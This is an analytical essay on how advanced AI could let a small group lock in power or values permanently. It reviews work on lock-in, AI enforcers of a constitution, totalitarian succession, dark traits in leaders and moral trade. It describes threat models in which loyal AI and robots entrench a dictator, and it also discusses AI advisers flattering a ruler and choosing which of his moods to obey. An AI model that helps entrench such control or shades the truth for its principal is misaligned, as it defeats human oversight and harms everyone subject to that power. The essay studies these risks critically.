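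A small group could try to catch its own mistakes by training several AI advisers by different methods, publishing honest statistics, letting towns try policies it dislikes, and paying people to find its errors. All of these would help, and a wise group would probably do them. But since nobody could overrule the group, it could stop as soon as the criticism became unwelcome. Mao's defence minister told him in writing that the harvest reports were false, more than a year before the worst of the famine was over, and Mao dismissed him.

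## Plans that last and decisions that cannot be undone

China reversed many of Mao's policies only after he died in 1976. Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives and began moving the country towards a market economy. Anyone with a thousand-year plan would want to prevent this kind of reversal, since a successor could abandon a good plan just as easily. But any method of making a good plan permanent would also have let Mao make his policies permanent.

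### What lock-in means

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, but far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly every mental task.) The paper also defines *global value lock-in*, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

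The world can keep changing after a lock-in. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the example of a contest between the United States and China to dominate the world after superintelligence. The winner's system of government might change dramatically over the centuries, but the result would still affect how good the future was likely to be. The definition also covers rulers who could change course but never want to, which MacAskill considers one of the central cases. The definition is vague, however, because nobody can say exactly how large a fall in uncertainty must be to count.

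*What is lock-in?* quotes a stricter definition by Riedel, which requires a singleton run by AGI whose values never change. That definition would exclude a world divided forever between two unchanging powers, though the people living in it might be just as unable to change it.

Under the broader definition, a small group could cause lock-in before deciding on any plan. Once nobody else could overrule its members, the range of likely futures would depend mostly on what they might come to want.

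### An AI that enforces a constitution

The main mechanism in *AGI and Lock-in* uses AI to do what human institutions have never done reliably. MacAskill explains it by imagining a single dominant power that wants to keep a constitution in force forever:

1. The power trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives this AI the means of enforcement. The AI could run the country itself, or military and police robots could obey the constitution and consult the AI when the meaning was unclear. They would also stop anyone from building robots that weren't loyal to it.
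3. It stores copies of the AI's weights, the numbers that determine how the AI behaves, in several places.
4. As the enforcing AIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a simpler version, in which a regime keeps replacing its AI workers with new copies of one perfectly loyal model.

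Storing the weights is the easy part. An archive with a 1% chance of destruction each year has a 0.004% chance of surviving for a thousand years. But if the owners keep three such archives and replace any lost ones every year, the weights would be lost only if all three were destroyed in the same year. The chance of that happening at any point in a thousand years is about 0.1%, if the failures are independent.

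It is much harder to make sure the AI has the right goal to begin with. A mistake in the original's training would last as long as the constitution, because later versions would share the mistake and comparing them with the original couldn't reveal it.

Even a correctly trained AI would have to apply old rules to new situations. Madison and Hamilton wrote most of *The Federalist* to defend the Constitution, yet by 1791 they disagreed about whether it allowed a national bank. A single saved AI might give more consistent answers. But someone would have to explain centuries of change to it before it could decide, say, whether a copied mind should have a vote, and that person could influence the answer. If the AI kept learning instead, its goals might drift, which the fourth step is meant to detect.

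The mechanism also needs protection from outsiders, who might otherwise destroy the archives, so MacAskill starts with a dominant power, though he thinks a single country could use the same method within its borders. Two countries could also bind themselves by treaty if each could verify the goals of the other's military AI, which nobody can do reliably today.

Finally, the founders would have to decide whether anyone could switch the system off. The constitution would last only as long as every future holder of that power wanted it to, but if nobody held it, even the founders could not fix a clause that turned out to be disastrous.

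### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

Human enforcers have never achieved anything so permanent. *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan, examines why by looking at governments that tried to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers. Such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" in less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991.

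Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or just unlucky. In excerpts he posted in 2005 on Econlib, an economics website, he argues that a totalitarian regime can last only if each generation of leaders believes in it. But while freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and officials who see how foreigners live may stop believing.

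North Korea has kept out most foreign influence and accepted falling behind its rivals as a result. The Kim family has ruled for three generations, since 1948, but South Korea now produces more than twenty times as much per person. A world government would not face this choice, because it would have no rivals to fall behind and no foreign examples to hide. Caplan therefore concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and that the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the problem of succession.

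Succession has been hard even for rulers who prepared for it. Francisco Franco supervised Prince Juan Carlos's education from when the prince was ten, named him as his successor in 1969 and had him swear loyalty to the regime's principles. Franco died in November 1975, and Spain held free elections in June 1977. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a discussion of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, one participant argues that a dictator tends to eliminate anyone almost as ruthless as himself, so a milder person inherits the job. A family dynasty might avoid this by raising an equally brutal heir, though another participant doubts that it works.

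In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. He also warned that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes might persuade people to create a world government that makes totalitarianism possible. This is a serious problem for the case for giving a few people control, which relies on fear of catastrophe.

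*Stable totalitarianism* rates the risk lower, because a regime would have to take several unlikely steps, first dominating much of the world and then entrenching itself. If each of two steps had a 20% chance, and the first did not make the second easier, both would happen only 4% of the time. But an army of loyal robots could help a regime with both steps. If the second had an 80% chance once the first had succeeded, the chance of both would be 16%.

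### Rulers who don't die and successors who don't disagree

Caplan suggested that a totalitarian regime might use genetics to choose its leaders. In another passage on Econlib, he notes that genes influence political views, so a party could exclude people predisposed to critical thinking. A more ambitious regime could breed loyal citizens and raise them in state orphanages. Breeding would be slow, and genes are a poor guide to any one person's opinions. If it worked, AI that monitored conversations and detected lies would find sceptics more directly.

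MacAskill describes technologies that could make such screening unnecessary. Suppose Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate him very closely. He could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last forever if there were no outside interference. But Stalin had many of his closest colleagues shot, so his copies might not have trusted one another for long. A dictator would be safer with an AI trained to be loyal than with one trained to resemble him.

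Mortal rulers could get a similar result by designing the next generation. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences people choose, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely supported him, and he would not need secret police if everyone knew that no one would ever rebel.

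The same technology could stop moral change without any dictator. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works similarly, a well-meaning society could end that progress by designing its descendants to share its values. People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, could make his faith immune to all future evidence, including evidence that he should undo the change.

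Other causes of upheaval besides foreign competition might also disappear. New inventions have often weakened old regimes, but a civilisation that had already discovered nearly everything would produce few of them. Even among rival powers, the balance of power might last if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill's main example is space, where the first groups to claim distant star systems might be able to hold them indefinitely.

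### Lock-in escape velocity

A group wouldn't need all of these technologies when it took control. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years very likely, and those 20 to make another 40 very likely. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. If the terms keep doubling, the first seven add up to 1,270 years.

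How long the group lasts then depends on how its risk of losing power changes. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years. The table compares three ways the risk could change after that.

| Chance of losing power | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every ten years | 0.003% | effectively 0 |
| 10% in each term, with each term twice as long as the last | 48% | 17% |
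| 10% in the first term, then half as much in each longer term | 81% | 81% |

In the first row, the group gets no better at holding power and almost certainly loses it within a thousand years. In the third row, it improves so quickly that nearly all the risk comes in the early terms. Historical autocrats did become safer over their first few years, as the coup records from 1948 to 1982 showed, but they still grew old and depended on other people. The group would need technologies that removed both limits for its risk to keep falling for centuries.

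If such technologies arrive in time, the outcome could be decided long before anyone has a machine that can enforce a constitution forever. A group that promised to hold emergency powers for ten years might already be able to keep control permanently.

MacAskill's most hopeful example is the US Constitution, whose framers may turn out to have influenced the distant future. Their liberal ideas have lasted for more than two centuries, and AI could enforce institutions based on them if the United States led the development of superintelligence. But Americans have amended the Constitution 27 times. The 1787 text required the return of people who escaped from slavery, and an AI that enforced that text unchanged would have kept this requirement in force.

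### How much could be settled this century?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future will be either wonderful or worthless, and each seems equally likely today, a one-third fall in variance would mean that by 2100 a well-informed person could be about 79% sure which it would be. That would leave plenty undecided, but it would be a lot for one century to settle if civilisation could last for millions of years. MacAskill thinks most of the reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking over.

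This is a personal judgement, and the essay gives no calculation to support it. It rests partly on the mechanisms described above and partly on forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. MacAskill also thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI will cause explosive technological and industrial growth, and that people in power will try to keep their power, as they usually have. Someone who accepted the forecasts but doubted that AI could enforce a constitution for centuries should expect a much smaller fall.

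### Why permanence might fail

Most rulers who wanted their changes to last forever have failed. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She died after five years on the throne, and Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. Rulers have found it easier to destroy something permanently than to build something that lasts. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

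MacAskill replies that past unpredictability doesn't rule out a lasting outcome, since a roulette wheel is also unpredictable until the ball settles. Past rulers failed to make their plans last because they died, couldn't choose their heirs' values and couldn't build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. New technology could remove all three limits, which is a good reason not to treat those failures as a guarantee that future rulers will fail too. But AI enforcers have no record of success, because nobody has tested one for even a few decades.

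A ruler might also decide not to make anything permanent. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator could later give up power or think carefully about ethics, which would keep many futures possible. He considers careful reflection less likely under a dictator, who would never have to hear an opposing argument or justify himself to anyone. Whether or not the people who gain such power tend to be willing to give it up, everyone else would be relying on their choice.

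Ordinary caution could also lead decent people to entrench themselves. A liberal government that left the future open would risk fascists winning later, and its leaders might think that reckless. Fascists would have the same reason to entrench themselves against liberals.

### Agreements worth making permanent

Some binding commitments could make concentration of control less likely. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse, describes a case in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have a 50% chance of dominating the world. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would fall to 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

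Moorhouse assumes that each country cares about proportional changes, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble, which leaves the loser with 1 unit and the winner with 10,000, is then only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, because going from 1 to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000. An equal split gives each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much as that guaranteed amount.

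The two countries have to agree while they are still unsure who will win. On Moorhouse's assumptions, a country that thought its chance of winning was above about 92% would refuse an equal split. Once one side had won, it would have nothing to gain from sharing. So a general rule against binding decisions before everyone has had time to reflect could prevent a deal that would keep power divided.

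Enforcement would be difficult, since the stronger side might break the agreement as soon as it could win. Moorhouse suggests that the countries could grow at the same pace, so that neither could gain a decisive lead through a single violation, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the deal. He is more hopeful than not that something like this could work. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that an agreement enforced too well might continue even after both countries came to regret it.

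People might also sign away something they don't yet understand. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens equal vouchers for shares in the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. To avoid similar mistakes, Moorhouse considers requiring people to show that they understand a deal, letting a later authority cancel deals that were clearly unwise when they were made, and capping the share of their future resources that people can commit, perhaps at 10%.

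The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. But a side that has become much stronger by the time of a review can demand better terms, so both sides may race to strengthen their positions beforehand.

Moorhouse also suggests that early deals could settle who owns future resources without settling how the owners use them. This seems like the right distinction for long-run planning. Two powers that permanently agreed to share resources could still change their minds about religion, animals or the rights of AI systems, whereas a permanent agreement about those questions would preserve any mistakes they shared.

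### What it is worth to keep options open

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) recommends either delaying lock-in or improving the decisions that become locked in. Governments could slow the development of AGI to allow more time for deliberation, require major treaties to be renewed, or temporarily ban claims to resources in space. A ban on space claims would be useful because the first division of star systems might be permanent.

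One of its examples shows how much reversibility can matter. In it, terrorists have a 1% chance of using bioweapons to kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but permanently make the future 5% less valuable, because society would be more authoritarian and less culturally and morally diverse. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Creating the government would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

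Now suppose the government dissolved after a century, once people had good defences against bioweapons. If civilisation lasted for a million years, losing 5% of the value of one century would barely reduce the total, and the expected value would be very close to 100. The temporary government would be better than none, and much better than a permanent one.

That result depends on the government dissolving. A 20% chance that it made itself permanent would mean an expected loss of 1, which would cancel the benefit of preventing extinction. And a government with enough surveillance to stop every bioterrorist would be unusually well equipped to stop anyone who tried to dissolve it.

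## Who ends up in power, and what power does to them

Whether a temporary world government dissolved on schedule would depend on the people running it. Lord Acton's remark that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely" suggests that they would try to stay in power, but it doesn't explain why powerful people so often behave badly. Perhaps bad people are better at winning power, or perhaps holding power makes ordinary people worse. If a town chose its mayor by lottery, bad candidates would have no advantage, but a decent winner might still become worse in office. Similarly, careful selection could keep bad people out of a small group controlling AI, but it wouldn't help if power corrupted the good ones.

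### Who wins a ruthless contest

In 1924, the year Lenin died, the Soviet Politburo had seven full members. By the end of 1940, Stalin was the only one still alive. He had four of the others killed in his purges, one of his agents murdered Trotsky in Mexico, and Tomsky shot himself to avoid arrest. Anyone unwilling to betray his colleagues would have been at a serious disadvantage.

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that such contests favour malevolent people. By this they mean people with very high levels of at least some of four traits:

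- *Machiavellianism* is a habit of manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends.
- *Narcissism* is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a constant need for admiration.
- *Psychopathy* combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy and guilt.
- *Sadism* is taking pleasure in other people's suffering.

Machiavellian and narcissistic people tend to want power more than others. Where there is no rule of law, people who are reluctant to murder their opponents tend to lose struggles for power.

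The historical evidence for this is hard to interpret because historians know how each leader's rule turned out. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that people may notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. They also point out that some autocratic systems have produced fairly benevolent leaders, and name Juan Carlos I of Spain, Mikhail Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius.

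Four of these five leaders were appointed or elected. Franco chose Juan Carlos, the Politburo chose Gorbachev, Lee won elections, and Marcus Aurelius's predecessor adopted him. Only Atatürk rose by winning a war. Five hand-picked examples can't prove much, but they fit the idea that people who win power by violence are worse than those who are appointed or elected. If so, a small group that seized control of AI in a coup would probably have worse members than one that a legislature appointed.

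### How common are dark traits among leaders?

Researchers have studied business managers much more than dictators. In *Corporate Psychopathy* (2010), Babiak, Neumann and Hare assessed 203 managers and executives whose companies had picked them for development programmes. Eight of them, about 4%, reached the usual threshold for psychopathy, compared with roughly 1% or less of the general population. But judging just a few people differently would have changed that percentage a lot.

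Larger bodies of evidence suggest a weaker link between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples and found a correlation of about 0.07.

Even a weak correlation between psychopathy and success matters when very few people reach the top. Suppose a contest selects one person in a thousand and the correlation is 0.07. If the traits follow a bell curve, about 1.8% of the winners will come from the most psychopathic 1% of the population. If a more violent contest raised the correlation to 0.3, the figure would be about 8%. On these assumptions most winners would still not be extreme psychopaths, but the risk would be far too high for an office from which nobody could remove the holder.

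All such figures depend on poor measures. Psychologists mostly use interviews and questionnaires, and a clever person can lie in both. Althaus and Baumann add that the people who are diagnosed are probably not the most dangerous, since someone with good self-control has no reason to see a therapist and may never commit an ordinary crime. The best-known psychopathy checklist counts impulsiveness and a lack of realistic goals as well as cruelty and manipulation, so a cruel but patient planner might score below a reckless petty criminal.

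Personal acquaintance isn't a reliable test either. President Truman met Stalin in 1945 and thought he "could be depended upon". Some praise of this kind was probably diplomatic, but many intellectuals admired Stalin, Hitler or Mussolini without any diplomatic reason to. Althaus and Baumann suggest developing tests that are hard to fake, such as questioning a candidate's former associates. Until such tests exist, a plan to give control of AI only to trustworthy people has no reliable way to identify them.

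### Sincere believers

Even a good test for selfishness would miss people who do terrible things for a cause. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. Fanatics often sacrifice themselves, which most narcissists and psychopaths would not do. But the leaders of fanatical movements have usually had strong dark traits too.

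By the same account, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and fanatical actors caused about 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period. The figures exclude accidental famines and depend on debatable judgements about each regime's motives. Even so, they suggest that honest advice would not have prevented most of the killing.

Fanatics are dangerous partly because they may be good long-run planners. A leader who expects to found a perfect society that lasts forever has a longer horizon than one who wants a comfortable retirement. Fanatics can also inspire followers to continue their work after they die. Most fanatical leaders have come to power through coups or revolutions, as Lenin and Mao did, but other ambitious people attempt coups too. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that fanatics and malevolent people might be only somewhat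 more likely than others to attempt a coup. They differ more in what they would do after succeeding.

Some widely held values could be catastrophic if a powerful person acted on them. The same work reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries about punishing evil people with extreme suffering. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11% to 14% agreed that humanity should create hell if it doesn't exist, said that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and thought that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was 19% to 25%. Many of these people would surely hesitate if they had to create hell rather than endorse it in a survey. But a small group could easily include someone who held such views, and a personality test might not reveal them.

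### Experiments that give people power

Researchers have to give people power at random to find out whether power itself changes behaviour. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with 478 business students in Switzerland. They made 162 of the students leaders, who decided how much money they and their followers would receive. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points to add 20 to the follower's pay, or gain 50 points by taking 60 from the follower.

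Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some also had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and reduced their followers' combined total by 180. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose to profit at the followers' expense.

| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

Leaders were chosen at random, so the difference can't be due to worse people seeking more power. But this doesn't show that power changed anyone's character. The fourth option was a bigger temptation, and it gave leaders two selfish choices instead of one. Someone picking at random would have chosen selfishly 33% of the time with three options and 50% with four. Having more followers may also have made selfishness feel less harmful. In a second experiment with the same structure, a leader's selfish choice meant a loss of 60 points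 for a single follower, but only 20 points each for three followers.

That second experiment, with 240 students, also tested whether good intentions would protect leaders from the effects of power. Before anyone became a leader, the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. The leaders then made fifteen decisions, and some gained extra followers and options along the way. More honest people behaved less selfishly at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of more power. Leaders who had both high power and high testosterone behaved worst.

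Entitlement may be part of the reason. Mead (2018) tested whether power corrupts people by making them more narcissistic, and expected the strongest effect in people with high testosterone. According to *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018), the results linked higher testosterone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. If power affects some people much more than others, the average effect is a poor guide to how it will affect a particular ruler.

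Powerful people may also stop seeing things from other people's point of view, but the evidence for this is weaker. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to remember either having power over someone or being under someone's power, and then to draw a capital E on their foreheads. A third of those who remembered having power drew it so that it looked backwards to everyone else, compared with 12% of the others. In another experiment, people who had been thinking about power were more likely to assume that a colleague would understand a sarcastic message. The replication project *Many Labs 3* (2016) repeated the sarcasm test with about 3,000 people and found almost no effect.

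Remembering power for a few minutes is also very different from having it. Bendahan and colleagues criticize earlier studies for this reason, and because participants in those studies may guess what the researchers expect. The leaders in their own experiments had real power, but only over small sums of money. The first experiment took about fifteen minutes, and leaders earned between $12 and $21.

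These experiments can't show how someone would behave after thirty years of ruling the world. They may understate the harm that power does, because the students had no time to get used to being obeyed, surround themselves with flatterers or invent excuses for what they had done. They may also overstate it, because the leaders were anonymous and never had to face their victims, and because being generous meant giving up money they could use, which would matter very little to a ruler with almost unlimited wealth.

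### Would secure power make a ruler kinder?

Some supporters of concentration think past rulers became cruel because they had to fight for power and could lose it. A medieval king who lost his throne might see his children killed, so he had a reason to kill his rivals' children first. They argue that fear and competition bring out the worst in people, so a ruler made completely secure by a loyal superintelligence should be at their best.

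The Roman emperor Augustus is a good example. In 43 BC, while he was still competing for power, he and two allies published lists that condemned hundreds of senators and other wealthy Romans to death. After he defeated his last serious rival, he ruled for more than forty years with far less bloodshed.

The argument also depends on most people feeling at least slightly more goodwill than malice towards others. Russian nobles, for example, exploited their serfs mainly for money, and relatively few seem to have been sadists. A noble who cares about a serf's welfare one-fiftieth as much as his own will help only when the serf gains more than fifty times what the noble loses. Few opportunities in nineteenth-century Russia met that condition, but almost every act of generosity would meet it for someone who owned several galaxies.

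Critics reply that rulers have usually treated people worse when they had more power over them. Leopold II was a constitutional king in Belgium and treated Belgians fairly well. In the Congo, which he ruled as his personal possession, his agents used murder and mutilation to force people to collect rubber. The same man ruled both, and the Congolese posed no threat to his life.

Supporters answer that Leopold needed people's labour to get rubber, whereas a ruler with AI would not need anyone's labour. But American settlers did not need the labour of Native Americans either, and drove them out because they wanted the land. A future ruler might want the space or energy that other people were using. He might also prefer to spend his wealth on new creatures designed to please him than on existing people. A ruler with goodwill towards most people could still neglect those whose interests he doesn't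 recognise. Supporters accept, for instance, that a basically decent ruler might never recognise that some AI systems can suffer.

Security might not end rivalry either. Many people today are in no physical danger and still worry constantly about what others think of them. Althaus agrees that competition for status, in which one person's gain is another's loss, could become more common as material scarcity fades. Supporters think this would often help, because the easiest way to win admiration would be to make people's lives better. Few people would choose to be remembered as a great villain if they could as easily be a great hero. But a vain ruler could instead have AI design subjects who admired him whatever he did, though he might not enjoy praise he had arranged himself.

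### Would the ruler keep learning?

The supporters' case depends most on what would happen over centuries. They expect the ruler to hear criticism, discuss it with an honest AI and gradually correct his views. He would have little reason to lock in his values, because that would limit his freedom. On this view, even a ruler who began with foolish or selfish plans would probably improve.

Critics doubt that comfort leads to moral growth. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and a ruler who could have any pleasure might never feel the need. A three-year-old who got everything he asked for probably wouldn't grow into a wise adult, and an adult with unlimited power might stop maturing for similar reasons. The ruler could ask the AI to help him become a better person, but nothing would require him to.

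More time doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that each year the ruler has a 1% chance of starting to reflect seriously, and a 1% chance of doing something that permanently prevents it, such as editing his mind to remove doubt. Over a very long reign, the chance that he starts reflecting before he makes it impossible is 50%. If the yearly chance of preventing it is 3%, that falls to 25%, however long he lives. The supporters' optimism therefore depends on rulers being much more likely to examine their values than to protect them from examination.

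Flattery could make this less likely, even if the AI flattered only on request. A ruler could ask his adviser to be a little gentler, then a little gentler again, without ever deciding to stop hearing the truth, much as people avoid friends who raise painful subjects. Supporters think he would remember asking for the flattery. Governments also tend to resist AI that limits them, and the US government has already demanded that Anthropic not let its AI restrict how officials use it.

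Even an honest AI adviser would influence what the ruler came to value. Supporters expect that most people, if they reflected for long enough, would want roughly what would make others free and happy, while keeping a large share of resources for their own projects. But an AI could truthfully tell a ruler that he might find more fulfilment in Confucianism or Christianity. Whoever trained the AI might decide which possibilities it raised, and so which values guided the world a thousand years later.

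The AI would influence who the ruler becomes even if it tried simply to obey him. Suppose he gets drunk and orders it to cut down a redwood forest for solar panels, and it knows that he will be horrified in the morning. If it obeys, the world will be subject to whatever he orders in his worst moods. It could wait until he is sober, but then it would be choosing which version of him to serve. Over centuries, such choices would do much to shape the person he became.

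Reflection also may not improve people whose deepest values are cruel. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* points out that a sadist may enjoy suffering for its own sake, and a fanatic may believe that wrongdoers deserve extreme pain. More thought could make either more consistent without making them kinder. Althaus and Baumann add that malevolent traits seem fairly stable over a lifetime and have no established treatment.

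One supporter accepts this danger and puts the chance of a very bad outcome under a single ruler at 1% to 10%, expecting a good or very good outcome otherwise. This is a rough personal estimate that mostly reflects the risk that the person who gains control is truly horrible. The range is plausible for that risk alone, since it includes the 1.8% and 8% calculated above, although an extreme psychopath does not necessarily want to create mass suffering. But the estimate also assumes that nearly anyone else would correct their mistakes through reflection, and there is much less evidence for that than for the claim that fear makes rulers violent.

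### Depending on other people

A ruler with no rivals might also lose one of the main reasons that people behave well. In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues that most people have a mixture of kind and selfish desires, and that other people reward the kind ones. A shopkeeper who cheats, for example, loses customers. Others often see through people who only pretend to be good, so it can be easier to become someone others can trust.

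On Cotton-Barratt's account, power corrupts by protecting people from the pressures that keep selfish desires in check. Others can no longer reward or punish the powerful person very much, and they hide bad news and criticism from them. Someone who does wrong to gain power may also invent justifications, which make the next wrong easier. Cotton-Barratt concedes that absolute power would end the need to do wrong to gain more of it, but it would also fully isolate the person from everyone who could have restrained them.

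This explanation and the supporters' argument both attribute bad behaviour largely to circumstances, but they disagree about which ones matter. Augustus's example can't settle the question, because he no longer had a serious rival but still needed soldiers to fight for him, senators to govern provinces and farmers to pay taxes. His mildness may have come from feeling safe, from needing these people or from both. A ruler with robot soldiers and AI administrators would be safe without needing anyone.

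The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' first experiment were in a position more like that ruler's, because their followers could not punish them, replace them or find out who they were. Even so, 78% of the leaders with the most power took money from their followers. This suggests that removing fear isn't enough to make people generous, but it is only weak evidence about such a ruler, because the money mattered more to students than it would to someone with unlimited wealth.

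Cotton-Barratt accepts that some people might remain benevolent after many years of absolute power, but thinks it would be hard to identify them. A candidate's record would show only how he behaved while he still needed other people. To see how he behaved without that need, others would have to give him the power first, and they could not take it back if he behaved badly.

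## How the number of people sharing power affects the long-run outcome

Suppose a selection process managed to keep out every cruel, fanatical or power-hungry candidate, so that only ordinary people controlled the technology. It would hardly matter whether nine or nine million of them shared power if, given plenty of time and good advice, they would all end up wanting the same future.

### Would everyone come to agree?

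In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider the possibility that nearly everyone would work out what makes a future good and want to bring it about. If so, even a world dictator would have a good chance of creating a great future. A surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people with different moral views would keep agreeing as they gained more power to shape the world. They agree about things like health today mainly because health helps with almost any goal. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure makes a life go well, and someone who thinks well-being means getting what you want would both like to cure malaria. But if they could redesign minds, the hedonist might aim for pure bliss with hardly any wants, which the other would find empty. Small moral differences would matter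 more as people pursued their goals further, just as two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

Even people who share a moral theory might not agree on what to do. Two people who both wanted as much pleasure as possible would still have to agree on which experiences are best, and on what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. If there are objective moral facts, people's beliefs might converge on them, but the truth could seem so alien that few would want to act on it. Many people already give less to charity than they believe they should.

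Past moral progress is only weak evidence that people will come to agree. Much of it happened because mistreated people protested and went on strike. The chickens that humans slaughter, about 200 million a day, can't do that, and neither could AI servants designed never to complain.

### Moral trade

A *moral trade* is an exchange between people with different moral views that each side thinks makes the world better. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling and in return Annie stops dropping litter.

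Much larger trades may be possible in space. Suppose most people want the Milky Way to be full of happy, prosperous humans and care little about what lies beyond it, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much well-being as possible, wherever it is. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the utilitarians have all the other galaxies within reach. Both sides would get nearly everything they wanted, even though the utilitarians started with very little power.

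Moorhouse and MacAskill think a bargain of this kind is the most likely route to a great future, by which they mean one with most of the value of the best future we could achieve. Most people wouldn't need the right values, but somebody with those values would need something to bargain with. If a handful of people hold all the power, they may all lack those values.

Bargaining achieves much less when everyone wants unlimited resources. Two groups that want to fill the universe with temples to different gods can't both have the same galaxy. People who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom might still agree to create beings with both. But Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor point out in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) that even a perfect compromise between two equal parties only doubles what each would have had alone. A hundredfold gain would require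 one design that almost fully satisfied a hundred different value systems.

Without trade, the number of powerholders wouldn't matter on average. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has the right values, and everyone uses only their own share of the world's resources. A single ruler picked at random would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of using all the resources well. A million equal powerholders would include about a hundred people with the right values, who would use about 1/10,000 of the resources well, so the expected result is the same. The million do better only if those hundred can trade for resources that the others hardly want.

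### One person in ten thousand

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) uses a simple model, which it credits to MacAskill, to estimate how much better they might do. The model has three types of powerholder:

- *Bodhisattvas* have the right values and want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds. The name comes from the Buddhist ideal of a person devoted to helping others.
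- *Rivals* want just as many resources for something incompatible, such as endless copies of themselves, or a universe that nobody touches.
- *Easygoers*, by far the largest group, want a good life in the Milky Way and don't much mind what happens elsewhere.

An auction then divides up space. Easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies, while bodhisattvas and rivals split the distant ones, which make up nearly all the resources. With *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future has *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value.

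Let *p* be the share of people who are bodhisattvas and *q* the share who are rivals. With *N* powerholders drawn at random, the expected value of the future is

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one powerholder is a bodhisattva or a rival. If none is, nobody uses the distant galaxies, and in the model the future is worth roughly nothing. If at least one is, the bodhisattvas' average share is *p*/(*p* + *q*).

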